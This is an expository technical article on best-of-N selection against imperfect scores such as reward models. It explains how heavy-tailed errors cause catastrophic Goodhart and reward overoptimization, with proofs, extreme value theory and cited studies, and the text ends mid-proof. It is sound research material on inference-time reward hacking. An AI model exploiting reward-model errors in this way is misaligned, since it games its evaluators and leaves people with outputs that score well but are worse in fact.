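# How the tail of a model's error decides whether its top-scoring choice is good

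## Choosing the option with the highest score

In many decisions, people have a large number of options and cannot directly observe how good each one is, so they score them all with an imperfect model and choose the one with the highest score. An engineering team runs ten thousand bridge designs through a simulator and builds the one with the best simulated performance. A company draws 64 answers to a question from a language model, scores each with a reward model (a model trained to score the outputs of an AI system) and sends the user the top-scoring answer. People use a model because evaluating every option directly would take too much work or money. *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human work, so OpenAI trains a model to predict human preferences and uses its predictions instead.

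The option with the highest score comes first partly because it is good and partly because the model erred in its favour, and having more options gives more chances for a large error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The more general idea is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) notes that this wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was about statistical regularities that break down once someone relies on them for control.

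Taken literally, the law is too strong. Selecting hard on an imperfect score sometimes works very well and sometimes achieves nothing, even when the scores in both cases look equally accurate on ordinary options. Much of the difference comes from how often the model makes very large errors.

### True value, error and score

Write V for the true value of an option, meaning how good it really is, and U for the score that the model gives it. The error X is the difference between them, so that

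U = V + X.

A bridge design with a true value of 70 and an error of +12 scores 82. It beats a design with a true value of 78 and an error of +1, which scores 79, because the person choosing sees only the scores.

The equation is true by definition, because X is U minus V. The usual starting assumption about X is that it is independent of V, so knowing how good an option is gives no information about the model's error on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume this, as does *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay whose main example is a human rating proposed research plans, where X is the rater's error. The essay also notes that independence fails in practice, because more complicated plans probably vary more in how much good they do and are also harder to evaluate.

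V is hidden by definition, so studying the problem requires a setting where it is visible. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, which gave them both U and V for every answer. Other researchers use mathematics or programming problems, where a checker can establish whether an answer is correct and V is either 1 or 0.

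### Two forms of selection

One way to select is to keep every option whose score exceeds a threshold, or equivalently a fixed top fraction of the options, and pick one of them at random. The other is best-of-N, which draws N options at random from a fixed source and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N is common in work on language models because it is simple and needs no further training. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browses the web to answer questions, best-of-64 outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning.

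Ranks make the two easy to compare. Let u be the fraction of the source's options that score below a given option, so that u = 0.99 marks the edge of the top 1%. If no two options tie, the rank of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold that keeps the top fraction q therefore returns an option whose rank is spread evenly between 1 − q and 1. For best-of-N, the winner's rank is at most u only if all N draws have rank at most u, and the probability of that is u multiplied by itself N times, or u^N. The slope of this function is the probability density of the winner's rank:

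N u^(N−1).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues derive the distribution of the highest-scoring option this way in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026), which studies image models, gives the same density.

The two forms agree closely when N is about one over the fraction kept. Take N = 64 and a threshold that keeps the top 1/64. The threshold gives an average rank of 0.992 and best-of-64 gives 0.985. About 63% of best-of-64 winners lie in the top 1/64, and 95% lie in the top 3/64. Best-of-N is thus slightly the gentler of the two. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, puts a number on the gap: it is ln N for the threshold and ln N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N, so the difference stays below 1 however large N becomes. (Beirami and colleagues show that the second formula is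 only an upper bound when the source can produce the same output twice. With a source that has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed ln 2.)

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study a rule that combines the two. It draws N options and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With M fixed, drawing more options makes the threshold more precise without making the selection stricter.

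Both forms leave the source of options unchanged. Training a language model to produce high-scoring answers changes that source, so a result about selection may not apply to training.

### Average accuracy and the winner

People usually judge a scoring model by an average, such as its mean squared error, its correlation with true value, or how often it ranks the better of two options higher. These averages are over ordinary draws from the source, but best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N draws. The quantile u of the winner's score has density N u^(N−1), which concentrates near u = 1 as N grows, so more of the winners come from the top of the score distribution.

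| N | Winners from the top 10% of scores | Winners from the top 1% | Winners from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% |

With N = 64 options, the highest-scoring option comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, even though that top 1% gets only 1% of the weight in any average over ordinary options.

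*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected true value of the best-of-N winner from the calibration curve Q(u), which gives the average true value of options at score rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The expected value is the average of Q(u) weighted by the density of the winner's rank, or the integral of Q(u) N u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. For a given N, the scores affect this value only through Q. Any rescaling that preserves their order, such as doubling every score, leaves the winner unchanged. When N is large, the expected value depends mainly on Q near u = 1.

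How much damage can a fault in that stretch do? Suppose a model works as intended except in the top fraction d of its scores, where the options are worse than they should be. The fault affects the result only if the winner comes from that top fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − d)^N. This is never more than N × d. When it does happen, the loss cannot exceed the whole range of V. So, as Gui and colleagues prove, the fault changes the expected result by at most

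N × d × (range of true value).

Suppose V runs from 0 to 100 and the fault is confined to the top 0.1% of scores. Averaged over all options, the loss is at most 0.1 points, and a test on 200 random options would contain no faulty case about four times in five. The expected loss is at most 1 point with N = 10 and at most about 6 points with N = 64. With N = 1,000, the exact expression gives a maximum of 63 points. A rare fault of any kind hardly matters when N is small, so success at small N is poor evidence about large N.

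*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a small model with only a handful of possible outputs, so every probability can be computed exactly. The score overrates outputs that are rare and poor. A random draw has an average true value of 0.31. At moderate N, best-of-N raises this to about 0.68 because the rare outputs seldom appear among the draws. When N reaches the thousands, at least one nearly always appears, and the average true value falls towards 0.10.

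Average accuracy supports only a weak guarantee, which gets weaker as N grows. The density N u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so best-of-N makes no option more than N times as likely as it was in the source. Sriraman and Block use this to show that if a model misorders a small share of random pairs, the corresponding error rate among winners can be up to N times as large. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from mean squared error instead and find that the possible loss grows as the square root of the product of N and that error. Ignoring constants, a mean squared error as small as 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1 permits a loss of 0.1 at N = 100 and of the entire scale at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about this much. An actual model may do far better than these worst cases, but its mean squared error is not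 enough to tell whether it does.

Accuracy on pairs has a similar limit. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. Going from one draw to two improves the result exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. When N is very large, the result depends on whether the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, which pairwise accuracy doesn't determine. A model can therefore score right answers above wrong ones more than half the time and still pick wrong answers almost every time at large N.

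### What can happen to true value

As N grows without limit, the winner's rank approaches 1, and its expected true value approaches whatever value the calibration curve has at its upper end. There are four broad possibilities:

- True value keeps rising, towards the best that the source can produce, or without limit if V has no ceiling.
- It levels off somewhere above the average, after which further draws cost effort and bring no improvement.
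- It returns to the average. The winner of an enormous contest is then worth no more than an option picked at random, although its score is spectacular. The usual name for this outcome is catastrophic Goodhart.
- It falls below the average, and picking at random would have been better.

If error is independent of true value, the last of these cannot happen. A better option needs less upward error to clear any given threshold, so the options that clear it are on average at least as good as the rest. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this result as an exercise. If error can depend on true value, the options that clear the threshold can be worse on average than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which their expected true value falls without limit as the threshold rises, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value.

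Because N is always finite in practice, how true value changes as N grows can matter as much as its limit. True value may rise for a while and then fall, in which case some finite N is best. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that expected true value under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues state more carefully that the curve of expected true value against N has no more turning points than the calibration curve. A single peak is therefore guaranteed only if the calibration curve turns at most once, which seems a reasonable guess for many models.

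### One scorer in two worlds

A running example compares two worlds that differ only in the shape of the error's distribution. In both, V has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is independent of V and also has mean 0 and variance 1. This changes the large errors while holding the usual measures of accuracy fixed.

X follows a normal distribution in the normal world and a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom in the Student world. The Student t distribution is also symmetric and bell-shaped, but it produces very large values far more often. Its variance is 3, so dividing each draw by √3 makes the variance 1.

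The mean squared error is 1 in both worlds, and the correlation between score and true value is the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give this correlation as 1/√(1 + r), where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. Here r is 1, so the correlation is 0.71.

The Student world looks better than the normal world on everyday checks. Half of its errors are smaller than 0.44 in size, compared with 0.67 in the normal world. Given two random options, its scores put the better one first about 79% of the time, compared with 75%. The variances match only because a small number of errors in the Student world are very large.

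The winner's rank has the same distribution in both worlds, with density 64u^63 when N = 64. So any difference in how good the winner is must come from the true values at the top ranks, which mean squared error and correlation do not determine.

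## Light tails, heavy tails and the largest of many errors

Best-of-N favours options with large positive errors, so it matters how often the error X is very large. The tail of X gives this probability for every level x:

T(x) = P(X > x).

Large negative errors have a tail too, but they only push options down the ranking, so "tail" here always means the upper one.

Two error distributions can have the same variance but very different tails. Errors above 1 are less common in the Student world than in the normal world (9% of options against 16%), and errors above 2 are about equally common in both. But errors above 3 are five times as common in the Student world. An error above 5 occurs once in about 600 options in the Student world and once in about 3.5 million in the normal world. For errors above 10, the figures are once in about 4,800 and once in about 10^23. A small test can easily miss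 the difference, because a sample of 100 options from the Student world has an even chance of containing no error above 3.

### Six kinds of tail

The table lists six standard shapes, with one example of each.

| Tail | Example | T(x) | T(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 − x up to x = 1, then 0 | 0 |
| Normal | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | close to e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)) for large x | 8 × 10^−24 |
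| Exponential | Unit exponential | e^(−x) | 0.00005 |
| Stretched exponential | Exponent ½ | e^(−√x) | 0.04 |
| Lognormal | e^Z, where Z is the normal example | P(Z > ln x) | 0.01 |
| Power law | Index 3, smallest value 1 | x^(−3) | 0.001 |

A stretched exponential has a tail like e^(−x^k) with k between 0 and 1, and a power law with index a has a tail like x^(−a). The Student world's error follows a power law with index 3 at high levels, where T(x) is close to 0.21/x³.

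One way to compare the shapes is by the fraction of draws above one level that are also above the level one unit higher. For the normal, fewer than 1% of draws above 4 are also above 5, and the fraction keeps shrinking at higher levels. For the exponential, the fraction is 37% at every level. For the power law, 51% of draws above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of draws above 100 are also above 101. Doubling the level always divides the power law's probability of exceeding it by the same number, which is 8 when the index is 3.

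The last column of the table is not in order because the stretched exponential has a larger tail than the power law at x = 10. The power law overtakes it for good only at about x = 290. A tail's type describes its behavior at large enough x, which may be far beyond the errors that a given selection reaches.

### Light, heavy, long and subexponential

A distribution is light-tailed if its tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, meaning that there are positive constants C and c such that T(x) is at most C e^(−cx) for every positive x. Otherwise it is heavy-tailed. Bounded, normal and exponential tails are light, and the other three in the table are heavy.

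*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) uses an equivalent definition, in which X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a study of reward models, uses a slightly stricter one, in which e^(tx) T(x) must grow without limit for every positive t. The definitions differ only for tails that fall very irregularly.

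Strictly speaking, a real reward model cannot have heavy-tailed errors. It accepts texts only up to some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible inputs and its error has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Multiplying two independent exponential quantities is enough to produce a heavy tail, as Wierman shows in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*. With unit exponentials, the product exceeds x whenever both factors exceed √x, so the probability that it exceeds x is at least e^(−√x) × e^(−√x) = e^(−2√x). This falls more slowly than any exponential in x. A product of many independent positive factors tends towards a lognormal shape, because its logarithm is a sum. A simulator in which each step magnifies the previous step's error could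 plausibly have heavy-tailed errors.

Theorems about heavy tails usually need some extra regularity. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2008), in *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions*, define a distribution as long-tailed if, for every fixed distance a,

T(x + a) / T(x) → 1 as x grows.

An error that exceeds a very high level then almost certainly exceeds it by a further 1, or by a further 100 if the level is high enough. The power law, the lognormal and the stretched exponential all have this property. The exponential does not, since the chance of exceeding a level by a further 1 stays at 37% however high the level is. For a normal error that chance falls to 0 as the level rises, so the normal has a lighter tail than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues require this stronger kind of lightness in one of their theorems about thresholds.

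Every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but some heavy-tailed distributions are not long-tailed. Suppose an error equals 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The tail is heavy because T(x) is at least 1/x for all x ≥ 1. But T(x) drops by half at every power of two, however large, so the distribution is not long-tailed.

Subexponential distributions are the class that matters most for selection. Take two independent draws X₁ and X₂ from a distribution of positive values. The distribution is subexponential if

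P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

Errors can be negative, and for distributions on the whole number line Foss and colleagues also require the long-tailed property. When x is high, the probability that at least one of the two draws exceeds x is about 2T(x). The condition on the sum therefore means that the sum exceeds a high level hardly more often than at least one of the draws does.

Some long-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but these are deliberately constructed examples. According to Foss and colleagues, practically all heavy-tailed distributions that arise in applications are subexponential. The subexponential distributions in their textbook, *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, include the Pareto (the power law in the table), the lognormal and certain Weibull distributions (the family that contains stretched exponentials). The Student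 world's error is also subexponential.

"Subexponential" has a nearly opposite meaning in the branch of probability that studies how closely averages concentrate around their mean, which machine-learning theorists use a great deal. There it describes a variable whose tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. A normal error is subexponential in that sense but not in the one used here.

### Why finite variance does not make a tail light

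The variance of an error with mean 0 is the average of X², which is finite whenever the tails on both sides fall somewhat faster than 1/x². For a tail to be light, the average of e^(sX) must be finite for some positive s. This is a much stronger condition, because e^(sx) eventually outgrows every power of x. A power law with index a has a finite average of X^n only when n is less than a. With index 3, the mean and variance are finite, but the average of X³ is infinite. The lognormal and the stretched exponential are heavy-tailed even though the average of every power of X is finite for both.

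The variance limits the tail, but only loosely. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, an error with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds x with probability at most 1/(1 + x²). At x = 10 this limit is about 1%, while the actual probability is 0.02% for the Student's t error and about 10^−23 for the normal error.

### How fast the largest error grows

Among N independent errors, the expected number above x is N × T(x). The largest error is typically near the level where this number equals 1, which means T(x) = 1/N. Solving the equation gives very different rates of growth:

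- about s√(2 ln N) for a normal error with standard deviation s;
- ln N for a unit exponential;
- N^(1/a) for a power law with index a.

The next table gives the level that one error in N exceeds.

| Error | Formula | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal world | about √(2 ln N) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Unit exponential | ln N | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
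| Student world | about 0.6 N^(1/3) | 2.6 | 12.8 | 59.6 |
| Power law, index 3 | N^(1/3) | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Lognormal | e to the power of the normal value | 10 | 41 | 116 |
| Stretched exponential, e^(−√x) | (ln N)² | 21 | 85 | 191 |

The normal, exponential and Student errors all have variance 1, so their rows can be compared. With N = 100 options, the largest Student error is barely larger than the largest normal error. When N increases to a million, the largest normal error roughly doubles, while the largest Student error becomes about 23 times as large.

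For the normal distribution, √(2 ln N) is only a first approximation, and its values of 3.0, 4.3 and 5.3 are all too high. Yano and colleagues subtract (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)), which lowers them to 2.4, 3.7 and 4.8.

The distributions in the bottom three rows have different variances. The power law eventually has the heaviest tail, but its value is still the smallest of the three at a million draws. It overtakes the lognormal at about 3 million draws and the stretched exponential at about 24 million. When choosing among a few hundred options, the overall size of the errors can matter more than their tail class.

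### The three limits for the largest value

The largest of N errors also varies from one batch to the next, and extreme value theory describes how. Its central result is the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett stated in 1928 and Boris Gnedenko proved in 1943. The theorem is roughly the equivalent, for the largest value, of the central limit theorem for averages.

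Let M be the largest of N independent draws from one distribution. Suppose there are constants b and a positive scale c, both of which may depend on N, such that (M − b)/c approaches a fixed distribution as N grows, and that this distribution is not concentrated on a single number. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, the probability that the limit is at most y has one of three forms, where a is a positive constant:

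- Weibull: e^(−(−y)^a) for negative y, and 1 from 0 upwards;
- Gumbel: e^(−e^(−y)) for every y;
- Fréchet: e^(−y^(−a)) for positive y, and 0 otherwise.

Simple examples show where the three forms come from. All N draws are at most x with probability (1 − T(x))^N, which is close to e^(−N T(x)) when T(x) is small. For the uniform distribution, substituting x = 1 + y/N with y negative gives N T(x) = −y, so the limit is the Weibull form with a = 1. For the unit exponential, substituting x = ln N + y gives N T(x) = e^(−y), so the limit is Gumbel. For a power law, substituting x = N^(1/a) y gives N T(x) = y^(−a), so the limit is Fréchet.

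The largest error is more predictable when errors are normal than when they follow the power law with index 3. In 80% of batches of a million, the largest normal error lies between about 4.6 and 5.2, and this range narrows as the batch size N grows. For the power law, the range is 76 to 212. Its upper end stays about 2.8 times its lower end at every large N, so more draws don't make the largest error more predictable in relative terms.

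The theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. The error that takes the values 2, 4, 8 and so on has none, because the jumps in its tail never become small relative to the tail itself. The Weibull limit applies only to distributions with an upper bound. An ordinary Weibull distribution, with tail e^(−x^k), has no upper bound, and despite its name, its largest value has a Gumbel limit.

These limits match light and heavy tails only partly. A Weibull limit implies a bounded distribution, and a Fréchet limit implies a heavy tail, close to a power law. The Gumbel limit covers both light tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, and heavy ones, such as those of the stretched exponential and lognormal.

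The lognormal case follows from the normal one. The exponential function is increasing, so the largest of N lognormal draws is e^M, where M is the largest of N normal draws. For large N, M behaves like b + cG, where G has a Gumbel distribution and c shrinks towards 0 roughly as 1/√(2 ln N). When c is small, e^(b + cG) is close to e^b (1 + cG). Subtracting e^b and dividing by c e^b leaves G.

Evidence of a Gumbel limit does not show that errors are light-tailed, because the lognormal is heavy-tailed and also has a Gumbel limit. Some recent work blurs this point. Yano and colleagues introduce the theorem by pairing light tails with the Gumbel limit and heavy tails with the Fréchet limit. *The Three Types*, an online guide, correctly lists the lognormal under Gumbel but describes the whole group as having exponentially decaying tails.

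### How a large sum of two draws arises

A score is a sum of two parts, and their tails also determine how a very large sum probably arose. Wierman imagines asking 50 students for their heights and Instagram follower counts. If their total height is unusually large, many students are probably somewhat tall. If they have about a million followers in total, one student is probably a celebrity with nearly all of them.

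The same contrast appears with just two independent draws, A and B, from one distribution. The relative likelihood of a pair is the product of the two densities, so we can compare the likelihoods of pairs that have the same sum.

For two draws A and B from the normal distribution in the table, the product of the densities is proportional to e^(−(A² + B²)/2). If the sum is 10, A² + B² is 50 for the even split (5, 5) and 100 for the lopsided pair (10, 0), so the even split is e^25, or about 70 billion, times as likely. Given that sum, each part has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.7. If two independent normal parts with mean 0 have different variances, each part's expected share of a large sum is proportional to its variance.

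For two exponential draws, the product of their densities depends only on A + B, so every split of a given sum is equally likely. With heavier tails, uneven splits are more likely than even ones. For a density proportional to e^(−√x) and a sum of 100, the pair (100, 0) is about 60 times as likely as (50, 50). For the power law with index 3, the pair (99, 1) is about 400,000 times as likely as (50, 50).

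The reason can be seen on a graph with A on one axis, B on the other, and contours joining pairs that are equally likely. All pairs with a given sum lie on a straight diagonal line. In the normal case, the contours are circles around the origin, and likelihood falls with distance from it. The most likely pair on the diagonal is therefore its midpoint, where A and B are equal. In the stretched exponential case, the contours are the curves √A + √B = constant, which bend inwards towards the origin. The ends of the diagonal now lie on the innermost contour it reaches, so in the most likely pairs either A or B makes up nearly the whole sum. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the normal contours as convex and the heavy-tailed ones as concave. The exponential distribution, whose contours are straight lines, is the boundary between the two.

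Probabilists call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. When two draws from the power law with index 3 sum to more than 100, one of them exceeds 100 by itself more than 95% of the time. For two unit exponentials, this happens 2% of the time. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes the light-tailed pattern as one where both draws contribute about equally to the sum.

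The boundary between the two patterns is close to the boundary between light and heavy tails, but not quite the same. Lehtomaa shows that when positive draws have a known, very large sum, the curvature of the logarithm of their density determines how the sum is divided. Under a further technical condition, the draws share the sum evenly if the logarithm eventually curves downwards, and one draw makes up nearly all of it if the logarithm eventually curves upwards. A density proportional to e^(−x−√x) is light-tailed, but its logarithm curves upwards, so one draw makes up nearly all of the sum. A density proportional to e^(−x+√x) has a heavier tail, but its logarithm curves downwards, so the draws share the sum evenly. In some intermediate cases, such as gamma distributions, which include the exponential, the distribution of the draws' shares doesn't depend on the size of the sum.

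The two parts of a score usually have different distributions. Foss and colleagues prove that if one part is subexponential and the other's tail becomes negligible beside it, the sum exceeds a high level about as often as the heavier part does alone. For example, when a standard normal part is added to the Student world's error, the sum exceeds 10 only about 6% more often than the error alone does.

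## Light-tailed error that is independent of true value

An error that can never exceed some fixed size has the lightest tail. Choosing the top-scoring option is then safe for any number of options, even if the error depends on true value.

### When every error is small

Suppose that the model misjudges no option by more than e in either direction. Let B be the best option available and W the one with the highest score. Then

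V(W) ≥ U(W) − e ≥ U(B) − e,

U(B) − e ≥ V(B) − 2e.

The first line uses the limit on W's error and the fact that W outscored B. The second uses the limit on B's error. The winner's true value is therefore within 2e of the best option's. If a simulator misjudges every bridge design by at most 3 points, the design it ranks first is at most 6 points worse than the best one, however many designs the team tries. The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds even if the errors depend on true value or on each other, or if an adversary chose them.

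A loss close to 2e occurs when the model overrates the winner, W, and underrates the best option, B. For example, a design with a true value of 74.1 and an error of +3 beats one with a true value of 80 and an error of −3. *Simulation-Optimization of Systems of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the limit falls from 2e to e if all the errors have the same sign. More generally, W outscores B only if V(W) + X(W) ≥ V(B) + X(B), so the loss V(B) − V(W) is at most X(W) − X(B). The loss therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors, and a bias that is the same for every option doesn't add to the loss.

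A small average error gives much less protection than a light tail does. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that is wrong by 0.01 on every option has a mean squared error of 0.0001, and its top-scoring option is within 0.02 of the best one, however many options there are. If the same mean squared error comes from rare but very large errors, the top-scoring of 10,000 options can be worse than the best one by most of the scale.

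A cleverer selection rule does not remove this problem. Huang and colleagues consider every method that selects using the drawn options, their scores and how likely the source was to produce each one. For any such method, there are cases where a mean squared error of m makes it do at least ¼√(Cm) worse than an ideal policy that selects based on which options are actually good. Here C measures how strongly the ideal policy concentrates on options that are rare in the source. If the ideal policy picks evenly from one ten-thousandth of the source, C is 10,000, and a mean squared error of 0.0001 can make the method do worse by a quarter of the scale.

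A limit on every error is hard to establish because it covers options that nobody has drawn or checked. It is also stronger than selection requires, since the loss depends on only two errors, X(W) and X(B). *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers* (2026) makes the same point about optimization in general, where a two-sided limit that holds everywhere also restricts the model in regions where it could never select anything. The paper instead uses a one-sided comparison over the options that the model rates close to its optimum, and a certified limit on how good the true optimum can be.

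### Normal error

A normal error has no maximum size, so the argument above doesn't apply, and independence becomes important. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, both with mean 0. Let

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

and split the true value into two parts, V = kU + R, where R is whatever remains. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because X is independent of V. The covariance of kU with U is k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is also Var(V). So R has no correlation with U. For jointly normal quantities, zero correlation means independence, so knowing the score gives no information about R, whose mean is 0. Therefore

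E[V | U] = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

When the means are 0, the expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score, however high the score is. Otherwise, it is the mean of V plus the same fraction of the difference between the score and its mean.

In the normal world of the running example, both variances are 1 and the fraction is one half. The winner's score is √2 times the largest of N standard normal draws, on average, which gives these values:

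| N | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best option drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Taken literally, the winner's score is twice its expected true value at every N, but the winner is still a good choice. Its expected true value is 71% of that of the best option drawn, and this ratio equals the correlation between score and true value.

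Bad winners also become rare as the number of options N grows. Given a score u, the true value is normal with mean u/2 and variance 1/2, so the probability that it is below the average of 0 equals the fraction of options that score above u. Averaged over winners, this fraction is exactly 1/(N + 1). The winner is worse than the average option about 9% of the time among 10 options and about 1% of the time among 100.

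Larger normal errors slow the improvement but never stop it. For any variances of the true value V and the error X, the winner's expected true value is Var(V)/√(Var(V) + Var(X)) times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true value, choosing the best of 1,000,000 by score does about as well as choosing the best of 10 by true value.

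Adding noise can raise the average true value of the options kept if the threshold stays fixed. In the running example, a threshold of −2 on perfect scores keeps 98% of options, and their average true value is 0.06. With the normal error added, the same threshold keeps 92%, and the average is 0.11. The average rises only because fewer options pass. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that when the fraction kept is fixed, multiplying every error by a constant greater than 1 never improves the distribution of true value among the options kept, even if error depends on true value.

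The formula for E[V | U] appears in Gao and colleagues as an account of regressional Goodhart, the effect in which selecting on a noisy score also selects for noise. They prove it for a normal V with a normal error, and approximately for a normal V with an error confined to a very narrow range. In the second case, their proof shows that the expected true value at a score c is about

c + Var(X) × (slope of ln f at c),

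where f is the density of V. For a normal V the slope is −c/Var(V), so the correction pulls the score towards the mean. This approximation concerns a fixed score as the errors shrink. It doesn't describe what happens to a fixed error distribution as scores grow.

Gao and colleagues also observed that if this were the only effect, true value would always rise with the score. In their experiments, true value rose and then fell, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work.

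### A theorem for any sufficiently light tail

The normal formula depends on exact shapes, which nobody knows for a real model. Kwa and colleagues prove a result that needs only a condition on the error's tail T. Suppose that:

- X and V are independent;
- T(t + 1)/T(t) → 0 as t grows;
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Then E[V | U > t] grows without limit as the threshold t rises.

Normal errors satisfy the second condition, as do errors with tails like e^(−x^k) for any k above 1, but exponential errors do not. The distribution of V can have any shape, including a heavy tail.

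The theorem follows if, for any level c, however high, the average true value of the options that pass eventually exceeds c. To show this, the proof compares options worth less than c with options worth more than c + 1.

1. An option with true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v, which has probability T(t − v). For options worth less than c, this is at most T(t − c). For options worth more than c + 1, it is at least T(t − c − 1).

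2. Among the options that pass, the ratio of the low group to the high group is therefore at most

   [T(t − c) / T(t − c − 1)] × [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The second factor is fixed and finite because V has no upper bound, which makes P(V > c + 1) positive. The first factor goes to 0 by assumption, so low options become negligible compared with high ones.

3. A few low options could still ruin the average if they were bad enough. But within the low group, better options are more likely to pass, so the average of those that pass is at least q, the average of the whole low group. Since V has a finite mean, q is finite.

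4. Let L and H be the shares of low and high options among those that pass. The rest are worth at least c. The overall average is then at least Lq + (1 − L − H)c + H(c + 1), which equals c + H − L(c − q). This is above c once L/H is less than 1/(c − q), and step 2 guarantees that this happens for every large enough t.

Because c was arbitrary, the average grows without bound. A high score can come from high true value or from lucky error. An option worth one point more needs one point less of lucky error to reach the same score, and with this kind of tail, that last point of error becomes ever less likely as the score rises.

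The result also holds for best-of-N. Given the second-highest score t, the winner is distributed like a random option that scores above t. Its expected true value is therefore the average of E[V | U > t] over the possible values of t. As N grows, t rises without limit. Low values of t can't lower the average much, because when error is independent of true value, the options above any threshold are at least as good on average as a random option.

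Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N for N up to 65,536, with the standard deviation of the true value V set to twice that of the error. When the error was normal, the winner's true value kept rising with N, whether V was normal or followed a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom.

The proof gives only a loose bound on how high the threshold must be for the average true value to reach a given level. In the normal world, its inequalities guarantee an average above 3 only for thresholds of about 15 or more, which practically no option reaches. The average actually passes 3 at a threshold of about 5.7, which one option in 36,000 exceeds.

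A slightly weaker condition on the tail is enough. According to *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier write-up of the proof, T(t + a)/T(t) only needs to go to 0 for some fixed distance a. This covers errors that take only the values 0, 2, 4 and so on with rapidly falling probabilities, even though T stays constant over some intervals of length 1.

The same write-up warns that the result can fail if the tail falls very fast overall but in ever larger jumps. Let the error take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the probability of 2^n proportional to e^(−0.1 × 4^n), and let the true value V be standard normal. This tail is lighter than every exponential. At a threshold of 60, nearly every option that passes has an error of 64, which exceeds the threshold by itself, so the average true value is about 0. At a threshold of 90, an option with an error of 64 also needs a true value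 above 26, but that is still more likely than an error of 128, so the average is about 26. At 120, an error of 128 is the more likely explanation, and the average returns to about 0. The average keeps swinging this way as the threshold rises, so it does not converge.

### When a higher score is always better

Even with a smooth tail, the theorem does not guarantee that true value rises all the way. True value never falls if the error meets a stronger condition, log-concavity. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward parabola, and the uniform and exponential densities are log-concave too. Every log-concave density has a light tail. The Student world's error is not log-concave, because the logarithm of its density curves upwards for all errors larger than 1 in size.

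If the error is independent of true value and has a log-concave density f, the expected true value never falls as the score rises. To see why, compare a score s with a higher score s + d. An option with true value v needs an error of s − v to get the first score and s + d − v to get the second. Moving from the lower score to the higher one therefore changes the relative weight of v by the factor

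f(s + d − v) / f(s − v).

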